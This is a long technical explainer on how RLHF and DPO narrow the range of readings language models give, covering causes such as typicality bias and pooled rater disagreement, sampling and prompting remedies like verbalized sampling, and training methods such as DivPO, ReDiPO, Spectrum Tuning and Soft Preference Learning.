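Typicality bias doesn't necessarily favour the most common *reading* either, because the power applies to each answer. Suppose "tell his wife" has a 60% share, split equally among twelve wordings, and "press him to tell her" has 40%, split equally between two. With a power of 3, the second reading rises to 91%, because each of its wordings was more common. The bias can therefore favour a reading that people tend to express in a stock phrase over a more popular one that they express in many ways.

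### What pooling raters hides

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters without recording who made which. If response A beats response B in 55% of comparisons, the raters could all be nearly indifferent, each choosing A 55% of the time, or they could be split, with 55% strongly preferring A and 45% strongly preferring B. The Bradley-Terry reward is the same in both cases, but always giving A matters little to the indifferent raters and fails almost half of the split group.

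Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a reward function for a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. In their analysis, raters aren't labelled by group and may each provide only one comparison, so a developer can't group them afterwards and estimate what each group wants.

For example, suppose 60% of raters value A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If raters nearly always choose the answer they value more, about 57% of comparisons favour A. But A's average value is 0.36, and B's is 0.58. Training on the comparisons promotes the answer people value less on average, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

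Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of failure by *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and the example above has a ratio of 1.6 if the model always gives A. Their bounds depend on how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. They describe this with a number, written s here, in a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

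P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of A − value of B)))

When each rater provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 5 the exact limit is 2.5, so for some population even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average value. RLHF and DPO do worse. If there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, their distortion is at least about s. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with s, and under some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper bound. By contrast, Nash learning from human feedback, which selects a mix of answers that no other allowed mix beats on average, stays at about s/2.

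These are worst cases, so typical losses could be much smaller. Distortion also measures average satisfaction, not the range of answers, so a model that always gives the answer with the highest average value has a perfect distortion of 1.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show experimentally how the choice of raters and the treatment of their disagreements affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

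The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal amounts of ratings data from different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal participants improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative participants. The difference was 4.7 points for White over Black participants and 3.4 points for female over male participants. Each comparison measured either toxicity or emotional awareness. A rater's group doesn't capture all the differences, though, because agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

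How the ratings were combined and the scale used also affected toxicity. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote for each answer, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point one. Part of these gains may come from having more data, because majority voting turns 5,475 toxicity ratings into at most 1,761 labels and the two-point scale leaves out neutral ratings.

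Ali and colleagues tested the models at temperature 0, so their results show that pooling changes which behaviour a model learns, but not whether keeping disagreement in the data gives the model a wider range of readings.

### Narrow demonstration data

Supervised fine-tuning can remove readings before preference tuning begins, because at best it matches the frequencies in its examples. If 90% of the example answers to dilemmas like the brother's recommend telling the spouse, a model that learns them perfectly will recommend it 90% of the time. Preference tuning with a small λ exaggerates an imbalance in its data instead of just copying it.

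Datasets often contain only one answer per prompt, even when several are good. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling diversity unrelated to the PRISM questions in the Olmo 3 study, notes that training on one solution per problem misses many valid approaches, and that more solutions don't help if training still collapses them into one dominant pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also overfit, making the model's answers less varied than the examples it was trained on.

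Preference tuning could in principle restore a verdict that fine-tuning has made rare. Suppose fine-tuning leaves "keep the secret" at 1% and another verdict at 99%. At λ = 0.1, the optimum would make them equally common if just 61% of raters preferred secrecy. But raters often compare answers produced by the fine-tuned model. The chance that at least one of two answers recommends secrecy is only about 2%, so the reward model's training data would contain very few examples of that verdict.

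### Telling the causes apart

Because the causes can act together, finding one doesn't rule out the others. Each should still leave a different trace:

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Narrow demonstrations | The reading is already rare before preference tuning, and about as rare in the fine-tuning examples |
| Exaggerated majority | An evenly split model moves toward the raters' favourite, and moves further when λ is smaller |
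| Starting imbalance with equal rewards | The ratio between readings stays the same after tuning, whatever the value of λ |
| Typicality bias | Raters' preferences change when researchers swap which reading has the more predictable wording |
| Pooled disagreement | Individual raters repeat their choices when asked again, but differ from each other |
| Chance during training | Repeated runs that differ only in their random seed settle on different readings |

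The change in odds helps to separate typicality bias from an exaggerated majority. If typicality bias raises probabilities to the power of 3, tuning cubes the odds between every pair of equally good answers, so 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1 and even odds stay even. If tuning instead exaggerates the majority preference, the change depends on how many raters prefer each answer, and even odds can become lopsided. Researchers should calculate the odds from the model's probabilities where possible, because a sample of twenty answers can't distinguish 100 to 1 from 1,000 to 1.

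When raters' pooled choices disagree, researchers need to test the raters as well as the model, by checking whether each rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. If raters often reverse their own choices, much of the disagreement is noise, and favouring the majority does little harm. If they are consistent, separate reward models for different raters should favour different readings, and a single reward model obscures a real conflict between raters.

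The easiest way to check whether preference tuning caused a loss of diversity is to sample the model before that tuning begins. In Olmo 3, most of the loss on value-laden questions had already happened by then, so a better preference objective alone would have prevented only the smaller part of it.

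## Getting more readings without retraining

Users can try to get a wider range of readings from a finished model without retraining it. The easiest methods change a sampling setting or a few sentences in the prompt, while the most laborious need data from people or a second model. None of these methods can give a model a reading it doesn't already have.

### Temperature and truncation

To test the effect of temperature, a user can ask the question twenty times at a temperature of 1 and twenty more times at 1.5, then sort both sets of answers into readings. Whether the higher setting helps depends on the gap between the scores that the model gives its options. Suppose a one-word verdict can be A or B, and A's score is higher by g. At temperature T, the model gives B with probability

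1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

Temperature divides the gap, so it makes B common only if the gap was small to begin with:

| Gap g | Share of B at T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| 3.75 | 2.3% | 7.6% | 13% |
| 14 | 0.00008% | 0.009% | 0.09% |

Jang and colleagues measured gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 when they asked GPT-4o to give answers at stated frequencies. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, a user would see B about once in eight answers with the smallest of these gaps and about once in 1,100 with a gap of 14.

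A real model also has many thousands of other tokens to choose from. Suppose 10,000 of them make no sense in this position and each scores 20 below A. The model picks one of these nonsense tokens 0.002% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 31% of the time at a temperature of 2. Even at 2, the second reading, B, which scores 14 below A, appears in fewer than 0.1% of answers.

Truncation rules are meant to prevent this by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. As *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) points out, min-p can only remove diversity, so it is useful mainly alongside a higher temperature. It can also remove the reading the user wants. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature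 of 2, min-p discards B whenever the original gap is more than 4.6.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings behind that claim. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only one of twelve comparisons favoured min-p. In a second set of ratings, min-p did better only at high temperatures, where quality and diversity were both lower than at other available settings. *Control the Temperature* (2025) also found no clear winner among truncation rules, which mostly made the same trade-off between diversity and quality.

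Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They completed answers from many possible next tokens and had a judge model mark which tokens led to sensible text. Far down the model's ranking, sensible and senseless tokens were mixed together, so any cutoff either excluded some sensible tokens or let in some senseless ones. The losses multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the sensible continuations at each of ten points where the answer could branch, the model can still produce only about 11% of the sensible answers.

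The researchers also sampled the first two tokens only from tokens the judge had marked as sensible. The average embedding distance between answers was then 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best settings. These averages have wide margins (0.12 to 0.15 either way), but they suggest that the model has sensible alternatives that ordinary cutoffs miss.

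A higher temperature is therefore worth a quick try but is rarely enough. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that models still gave similar answers to open-ended requests at high temperatures. Jang and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.5 brought GPT-4o's answers to survey questions only 0.015 closer to people's in total variation distance. If garbled or off-topic answers increase faster than new readings, it is better to lower the temperature again.

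### Asking for a list with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, in which the model gives several answers at once. Their prompt tells the model to generate five possible responses, give each a numeric probability, and sample them at random from "the full distribution". A program should then draw one answer from the list, because models are bad at choosing at random. The program can use the stated probabilities as weights or give every answer the same chance.

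The method assumes that a narrowed model gives its most typical response to any request. When asked for one answer, it gives the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution, it gives a typical list, which can contain several readings even if the model writes the same list every time. The method relies on models being better at describing a range of readings than at sampling from it.

In Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, an ageing speaker tells a younger listener that seeing this decline makes the listener's love stronger, "To love that well which thou must leave ere long." "That" could mean the speaker, who will soon die, or the listener's own youth, or life itself. Suppose a model that is asked twenty times what "that" means always chooses the speaker. Asked for five answers with probabilities, it might return this list:

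| Answer | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The speaker, who is growing old | 0.55 |
| The listener's own youth | 0.20 |
| Life itself, which everyone must leave | 0.12 |
| The poet, who has not long to live | 0.08 |
| The listener's home, before a long journey | 0.05 |

The first and fourth answers are the same reading, and nothing in the poem supports the fifth, the imaginary journey. With the duplicates merged and the journey removed, the shares are 66% for the speaker, 21% for youth and 13% for life, and the effective number of readings rises from 1 to 2.4. A program drawing from the original five answers with equal chances would have returned the journey 20% of the time, four times its stated probability, so someone should check the list before drawing from it.

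In Zhang and colleagues' tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, measured by embedding distance. They also had people rate how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List without probabilities | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
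| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that including probabilities could even be a disadvantage. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when asked plainly for all of them, with a limit of 100, but 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A user who only wants to see the possible readings can probably leave the probabilities out.

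Verbalized sampling can recover much of the variety that post-training removes. When the preference-tuned 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 wrote poems, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. It also works alongside a higher temperature. It makes responses longer and lowers quality somewhat in smaller models. Quality also falls if the list of responses is too long. The tests did not include interpretation, but on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, almost all of the answers remained correct.

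The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. Lower thresholds made creative writing more diverse, but they are riskier for interpretation. In the sonnet example, only the duplicate and the error would qualify.

It is still unclear whose views the stated probabilities represent. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for US states with how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, and found a close match. But how often people write about California doesn't show how many would name it if asked. Similarly, critics may write more about a surprising reading of a sonnet than an obvious one.

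Some evidence comes from comparisons with real people. On Jang and colleagues' survey questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking GPT-4o to describe the population's answers, so a large error remains with both methods. Zhang and colleagues also had models play people deciding how much to give to charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, but this tests only the answers, not the probabilities attached to them.

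Different models also state very different probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' travel test, Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, so they can't all be right about the same travellers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues showing that models' stated confidence in an answer is mostly between 80% and 100% and usually a multiple of 5. The 0.20 for the listener's youth is therefore better taken as a rough guess than as an estimate of how many readers hold that view.

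Verbalized sampling has failed if the list repeats one reading in five wordings. It has also failed, less obviously, if the model lists seemingly varied readings for any text. Users can check for this by trying a line with only one sensible meaning. If the model still offers several interpretations with similar probabilities, the variety comes from the request rather than the poem.

### Varying the wording and the order of options

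Some uses need a separate answer from each call, such as a simulation in which each person acts on their own opinion. For these cases, Jang and colleagues developed *Prompt-Perturbed Argyle*. It modifies a method from Argyle and colleagues (2023) in which a model answers survey questions as people with stated characteristics. The modified version keeps the simulated person the same but randomly chooses one of four option orders, one of three question wordings and one of three ways to place the person's description in the prompt, giving 36 possible combinations.

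On 100 survey questions, the changes reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of real respondents from 0.46 to 0.36, or 21%, with no extra calls. On a subset of the questions, changing only the prompt's spacing, punctuation and opening words made no difference. Almost any added variety would bring such repetitive answers closer to people's, so the researchers also compared simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans. The difference between the two groups was in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%, so at least some of the new variety reflected real differences of opinion.

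Open questions have no options to reorder, but rewording them can also produce more varied answers. On five open-ended survey tasks, rewording raised the entropy of four small models' answers by an average of 0.98, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. The rewording must preserve the question's meaning. For example, changing "What does 'that' refer to?" to "Whom will the listener lose?" would rule out youth and life, two of the three readings of the sonnet.

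Reordering the options can also create variety unrelated to the text. If a program rotates four options evenly, a model that always picks the first will choose each one 25% of the time. The effective number of readings will be 4, even though the model's choices don't depend on what the options say. Recording the order in each call lets the user check whether the model's choices depend on position or content.

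Jang and colleagues note that their method can't add an option that the model rules out. It is also less accurate than asking for the whole distribution in one call, so it is a poor choice for someone who only wants to know what a population thinks.

### Conditioning on sampled values

*Dynamic Moral Profiling*, from Russo and colleagues, gives the model values to consider before it judges a dilemma. The researchers first counted how often each of 60 values appeared in Reddit commenters' explanations. They then used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of shares, to vary these overall frequencies for each topic. For each answer, they drew a profile of a few values with weights that add up to 1 and put it in the prompt. One profile for the brother's heart medication might give honesty a weight of 0.5, care 0.3 and autonomy 0.2, while the next might give autonomy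 the largest weight.

The average gap between the models' and commenters' rates of "acceptable" verdicts fell from 22 percentage points with a panel of several models to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The explanations also expressed a wider range of values, with a score that rose from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for commenters. Profiles built from six broad categories in moral psychology gave no improvement, so the detail in the commenters' explanations seems to matter.

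The method needs data from people, and the data gave it an advantage in this test because the value frequencies came from explanations of the same dilemmas the researchers used for testing, all from one forum. The gain could be smaller for new dilemmas or other people. Russo and colleagues also measured how well the verdicts matched the commenters', not the quality of the advice.

Profiles can also impose stereotypes. Even using a profile for a topic means assuming that people facing a family dilemma care about what this forum's commenters cared about. If a developer made profiles for religions or age groups, every simulated member would reason from the group's typical values, and none would represent a religious person who puts autonomy first.

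If the explanations mention the assigned values but the verdict never changes, the profiles have changed only the wording. A verdict that follows mechanically from one value is also suspicious, since the same value can support opposite choices. Someone who cares about autonomy might keep the brother's secret because it is his decision whether to share it, or tell his wife so that she can make her own decisions knowing the facts.

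### Combining models

Models from different companies often give similar answers, so asking several of them may add few new readings. Russo and colleagues' panel of models barely improved on the best single model, and no panel can supply a reading that all its members leave out. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router to choose among models, since none is the most diverse for every prompt. A user without a router can try a second model on the first few dozen prompts. If it adds no new readings, a third is probably not worth paying for.

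A base model is a more promising second source because it hasn't gone through the training that narrowed the assistant. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Ten answers from the base version fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, but a reward model scored their quality at only 1.28. The tuned version's answers fell into 2.58 groups and scored 7.62.

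BACo switches between the base model and the tuned model while generating a single answer. One rule uses the base model when its most likely next token has a low probability, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. Another uses the tuned model for punctuation and formatting. A threshold controls how often the base model is used. On a combined measure of diversity and quality, the best version of BACo improved by 21.3% on the strongest other methods that need no training, and human ratings supported the result.

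The tests covered creative writing, dialogue and general requests, so we don't know how many more readings BACo would find in a poem. The user also needs both the base and tuned versions of the model, and companies that sell access to closed models seldom offer the base version.

It is simpler to have the base model propose readings and the tuned model check them. For the sonnet, the base model could complete twenty short notes on the last line, and the tuned model could remove the nonsense, merge duplicates and rewrite the rest clearly. This uses each model for what it does well, but the tuned model may reject a reading just because it would not have produced it, so it should have to cite the words in the poem that rule a reading out rather than pick the best reading. If it rejects everything except its own usual answer, a person needs to review the rejected readings.

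### Choosing by whether the reading was suppressed or lost

If a reading already appears occasionally in ordinary answers, a slightly higher temperature may be enough. If it never appears but the model can argue for it on request, training has probably suppressed it, and the best first step is to ask the model for a list of readings. If the list omits it, the next step is to reword the question. Value profiles are worth the effort only when the user needs realistic frequencies and has data from the relevant population.

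In the example of the brother's secret, asking the model for a list of answers should bring out the answer that the secret should be kept, but getting it to suggest speaking to his doctor may require several wordings of the prompt or worked examples.

If the model can't give a reading even when different prompts name and explain it, the model probably lost it in training or never had it. Drawing more samples at a higher temperature will then mostly add errors. The base model, a different assistant or a person may still be able to supply the reading, which the user can put in the prompt. A developer has to retrain the model to make it offer the reading unprompted.

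## Training methods that keep more readings

To get a model to offer more readings unprompted, a developer can change its training data or its training objective. Changing the data works with ordinary training software. Changing the objective gives more control over how often each reading appears, but it often requires a way to tell readings apart during training.

### Keeping disagreement and rater identity

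Suppose twenty raters compare two answers about the brother who has secretly stopped taking his heart medication. Eleven prefer "tell his wife" and nine prefer "press him to tell her". The simplest record keeps only the majority's choice, which puts no limit on how far apart a reward model should score the two answers. Recording all twenty votes instead gives a best-fitting reward difference of 0.20, which correctly reflects the nearly even split.

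The most complete record also includes an anonymous ID for each rater. If each rater judges many dilemmas, the developer can use the IDs to distinguish consistent disagreement from noise. The developer can then train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or one model that predicts individual raters' answers.

Votes on websites are an easier-to-collect record of disagreement, because several answers to the same question can all receive them. *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses product reviews and the number of readers who marked each one helpful. Its method rewards a model for the votes its answers would receive and adds an entropy term that favours spreading probability over several answers. An ordinary method would instead copy the top-voted review, or pair it with the lowest-voted one for DPO. Because people wrote the reviews,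 the paper's method weights each one by the ratio of its probability in the model being trained to its probability in a model that stands in for the reviewers. The paper reports more varied answers with general abilities intact. But vote totals don't show who voted, so they hide splits between groups just as pooled comparisons do.

### Preferring rare answers that are also good

Ordinary DPO often pairs the best answer in a pool with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO formula but choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

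1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting called ρ determines how near. At 10%, the top group covers the highest tenth of the range.
3. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

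An answer counts as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words seldom appear in the other answers, or if a language model rates it as different. A rare but well-argued case for keeping the brother's secret could therefore become the preferred answer even if a case for telling his wife scored slightly higher.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chat requests and measured the variety of words in 32 answers to each test prompt. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing one answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, with an adjustment for length:

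| Model | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 1,181 | 42.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 1,327 | 41.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 1,455 | 42.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1,910 | 31.3% |

At 40%, DivPO matched DPO's quality and used more distinct words than the original model, even though its answers were shorter. At 50%, where every answer in the pool falls into one of the two groups, quality dropped. DivPO's answers were also about twice as long as DPO's at this setting, which inflates the count of distinct words.

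Varied wording is weak evidence of varied readings. DivPO could select an oddly phrased "tell his wife" over a plainly phrased "keep the secret" because the odd phrasing is less probable. It also can't select a reading that is missing from the pool. If the model recommends secrecy 1% of the time, a pool of 32 answers will contain no such recommendation 72% of the time.

### Bringing back answers from the base model

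In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) get the missing answers from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, draws 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style but keeps their content. Filters then remove unsafe answers and those that score well below the assistant's average.

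Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is 1 minus its embedding similarity to the most similar other answer. The method pairs only answers with similar quality scores and labels the more diverse one as preferred. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity score and trains the assistant on them with ordinary DPO. Without matching on quality, the assistant would learn mostly which answers are better written.

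The researchers built the pairs from 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They then counted distinct answers out of ten on the 100 NoveltyBench prompts that its authors wrote:

| Model | Base | Assistant | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

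ReDiPO raised the assistants' scores by 134%, 33% and 44%. Asking the assistants for diverse answers helped much less. DivPO barely changed the scores, in contrast to its original results. One likely reason is that NoveltyBench counts answers that differ in substance, while the DivPO paper counted words. Samuel and colleagues also used different training prompts and their own version of DivPO.

The measured side effects were small. Llama's accuracy on precise formatting instructions fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. Compliance with harmful requests fell in all three models, but by less than the margin of error. DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is diverse, produced more distinct answers from Qwen than ReDiPO did (6.83 against 5.88 on a shared set of training prompts). But the DDPO model complied with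 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for the ReDiPO model.

Two of ReDiPO's steps could fail to preserve readings. The rewriting step may replace a minority verdict with the assistant's usual one. People who checked 30 rewrites per model found that the topic survived at least partly in 93% of cases for Olmo, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. But a rewrite can keep the topic of secrecy while reversing the advice. The diversity score also favours answers that appear only once. If three answers recommend secrecy, they resemble each other, so all three may score lower than a single eccentric answer that recommends telling his wife. Grouping the answers by reading before scoring them would fix this.

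### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning needs no preference pairs. Sorensen and colleagues start from a base model and train it on sequences that each contain many answers from one source, such as one person's replies to a survey. Each sequence begins with a description of the source, followed by questions and answers in random order. The model receives the whole sequence as input but is trained to predict only the answers.

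Before the first answer, the model has only the description and the question, so it minimizes its average loss by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. If 55% of people give one verdict and 45% another, a model that gives the first verdict a probability of 0.55 has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives it 0.88 has a loss of 1.02. Each later answer comes with more evidence about the person, so the model learns to adjust its predictions to that evidence. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description and don't train on the first answer, so the model also learns to work from examples alone. They train on the data only once, because repetition would encourage the model to memorize particular answers.

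The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on data sources kept out of training. Across three model families and five multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model predicted people's answers with a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its single best guess was seldom more accurate, so most of the benefit was in the probabilities. The researchers also compared the models' answer distributions with real ones, mostly from people. The tuned models were closer than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally close in 10 and further away in one. On a set of international opinion questions, Gemma 3's distance from people's answers was 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the ordinary assistant.

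The method also made the models easier to use than base models. On 22 tasks with checkable answers, the researchers prompted each model with only a task description and drew 100 answers per task. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary assistants and 5.8 for the base models. When the prompt also included three examples, the average rose to 44.2 for the base models and 49.2 for the Spectrum-tuned models, so the base models already had most of the variety but needed examples to produce valid answers.

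In another test, the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the ordinary assistants instead of the base models. The assistants then gave 33.4 different valid answers and matched target distributions as well as the tuned base models did. This suggests that additional training can reverse much of the narrowing, but it may also remove what made them good assistants. The paper's standard version, which starts from a base model, performs about as well as that base model on general tests and worse than the assistant, and it often ignores requirements such as "in five words".

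### Training toward a population

A developer can also fine-tune a model directly on answers from the people it should represent. This can correct a model that is too varied as well as one that is too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Before this training, three repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people from the same group agreed. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human rate. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

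Training on small datasets could make results worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B reached 2.2 times the human level early in training before it recovered. On programming problems, training moved all four models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it.

The paper explains why errors can go in either direction. Suppose people split evenly between two verdicts, so two people agree 50% of the time. A model that has learned a 60:40 split agrees with itself 52% of the time, and so does one that has learned 40:60, so either error makes it too uniform. But suppose people split 90:10 and the model, which started out even, has got only as far as 70:30. It agrees with itself 58% of the time, compared with 82% for people, and is too varied. The paper also proves a limit on the size of the error:

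|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL(people, model)

C is the chance that two answers match, and KL measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. A KL of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1 between the model's C and people's C. More data helps because it lowers KL. A model that predicts people's answers perfectly must also give answers as varied as theirs.

Collecting thousands of human answers to every question is impractical, so it matters whether the training carries over to new questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B, a very small assistant, on the percentage of Americans who chose each option on about 1,000 opinion questions. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance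 only to 0.17.

Jo then trained copies of the model on one topic each and tested each copy on seven others. Results improved for nearly every pair of topics, with some of the largest gains when a model trained on politics or COVID-19 answered questions about trust in institutions. The benefit therefore extends beyond the questions in the training data, at least among overlapping American survey topics.

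The side effects were harder to predict. Training on opinion questions lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said, raised that score but made the model's writing worse. About a third of its stories stopped early, and its jokes often had no punchline. The short training answers probably taught it to stop too soon, so longer examples might avoid the problem. A larger model might also react differently.

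### Separating variety from the pull toward the starting model

The methods above change the examples and leave the training formulas almost alone. Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, changes the objective. In the usual KL penalty, λ controls both the spread of answers and the pull toward the starting model. Soft Preference Learning gives the spread, measured by entropy, its own weight, w, and maximizes

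Σ p(y) r(y) − w Σ p(y) ln p(y) + λ Σ p(y) ln p₀(y)

The best possible model is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(λ/w) × exp(r(y)/w)

If w equals λ, this is the standard optimum. A larger w reduces the effect of small differences in reward. Suppose 55% of raters prefer "tell his wife" to "press him to tell her", the starting model is evenly split and λ is 0.1:

| Entropy weight w | Share of "tell his wife" |
|---|---|
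| 0.1 (standard) | 88% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 55% |

Soft Preference Learning can also help when the starting model strongly favours one answer. Suppose the starting model says "tell his wife" 90% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer "press him to tell her". With w at 1 and λ at 0.1, the trained model says "press him to tell her" 55% of the time, fairly close to the raters' 60%. Standard training at the same λ raises it to 86%.

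The formula also shows why a high w can hurt quality. If two answers have equal rewards but one was a million times less likely in the starting model, setting w to 1 and λ to 0.1 makes it only four times less likely. The tuned model avoids garbled text largely because the starting model gives such text a low probability. When a high w weakens that effect, the reward model has to recognize almost every kind of bad answer. This fits the researchers' finding that the method works best with w between λ and 1.

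Soft Preference Learning was tested on Mistral 7B, trained on a public preference dataset with λ at 0.1 and w between 0.1 and 1.1. The tests used three measures of quality and three of diversity, including GPT-4o mini's rating of how much the answers disagreed. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat every truncation rule tested. Quality still declined as w rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense. On mathematics, standard DPO was better for easy and medium problems, while Soft Preference Learning solved more of the hardest ones when given many attempts.

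*Preference matching*, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues proposed for preference collapse, is closely related. In its basic form, it sets w to 1 and drops the pull toward the starting model, which leaves

p(y) ∝ exp(r(y))

For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model gives each answer exactly as often as raters prefer it, regardless of how often the starting model gave it. The drawback is that the starting model no longer helps exclude bad text.

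Both methods spread probability over answers, not readings. Suppose raters like fourteen answers equally, and twelve are wordings of "tell his wife" while two are wordings of "press him to tell her". Preference matching then gives the first verdict 86% of the time, even though raters don't prefer it. To control how often each reading appears, a developer has to sort the answers into readings during training.

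### Rewarding answers for being different

Reinforcement learning can sort answers by their reading, because it draws several answers to each prompt before updating the model. A program can then give more reward to answers that differ from the rest. A simple version multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that give a different reading.

Suppose the model writes ten answers. Eight favour telling the wife and have a quality of 8, and two favour keeping the secret and have a quality of 7. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other nine answers that disagree with it. Each of the eight therefore gets 8 × 2/9, or 1.8, and each of the two gets 7 × 8/9, or 6.2. Training makes secrecy more common, which reduces its advantage. With many answers per prompt, the rewards are equal when about 53% of answers favour telling the wife. An incoherent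 answer gets little reward even if it is unusual, because its quality is low.

DARLING is a training method that rewards diversity and quality together. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, using a judge whose criteria for a different answer depended on the type of task. Both the reward and the number of functionally different answers generally rose during training. However, ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning didn't reduce that number either. The starting model was already an assistant, so much of the narrowing may have happened earlier. All the alignment methods also increased variety on tasks with one correct answer, where it is unwelcome, so any diversity reward for readings needs a rule that switches it off for factual questions.

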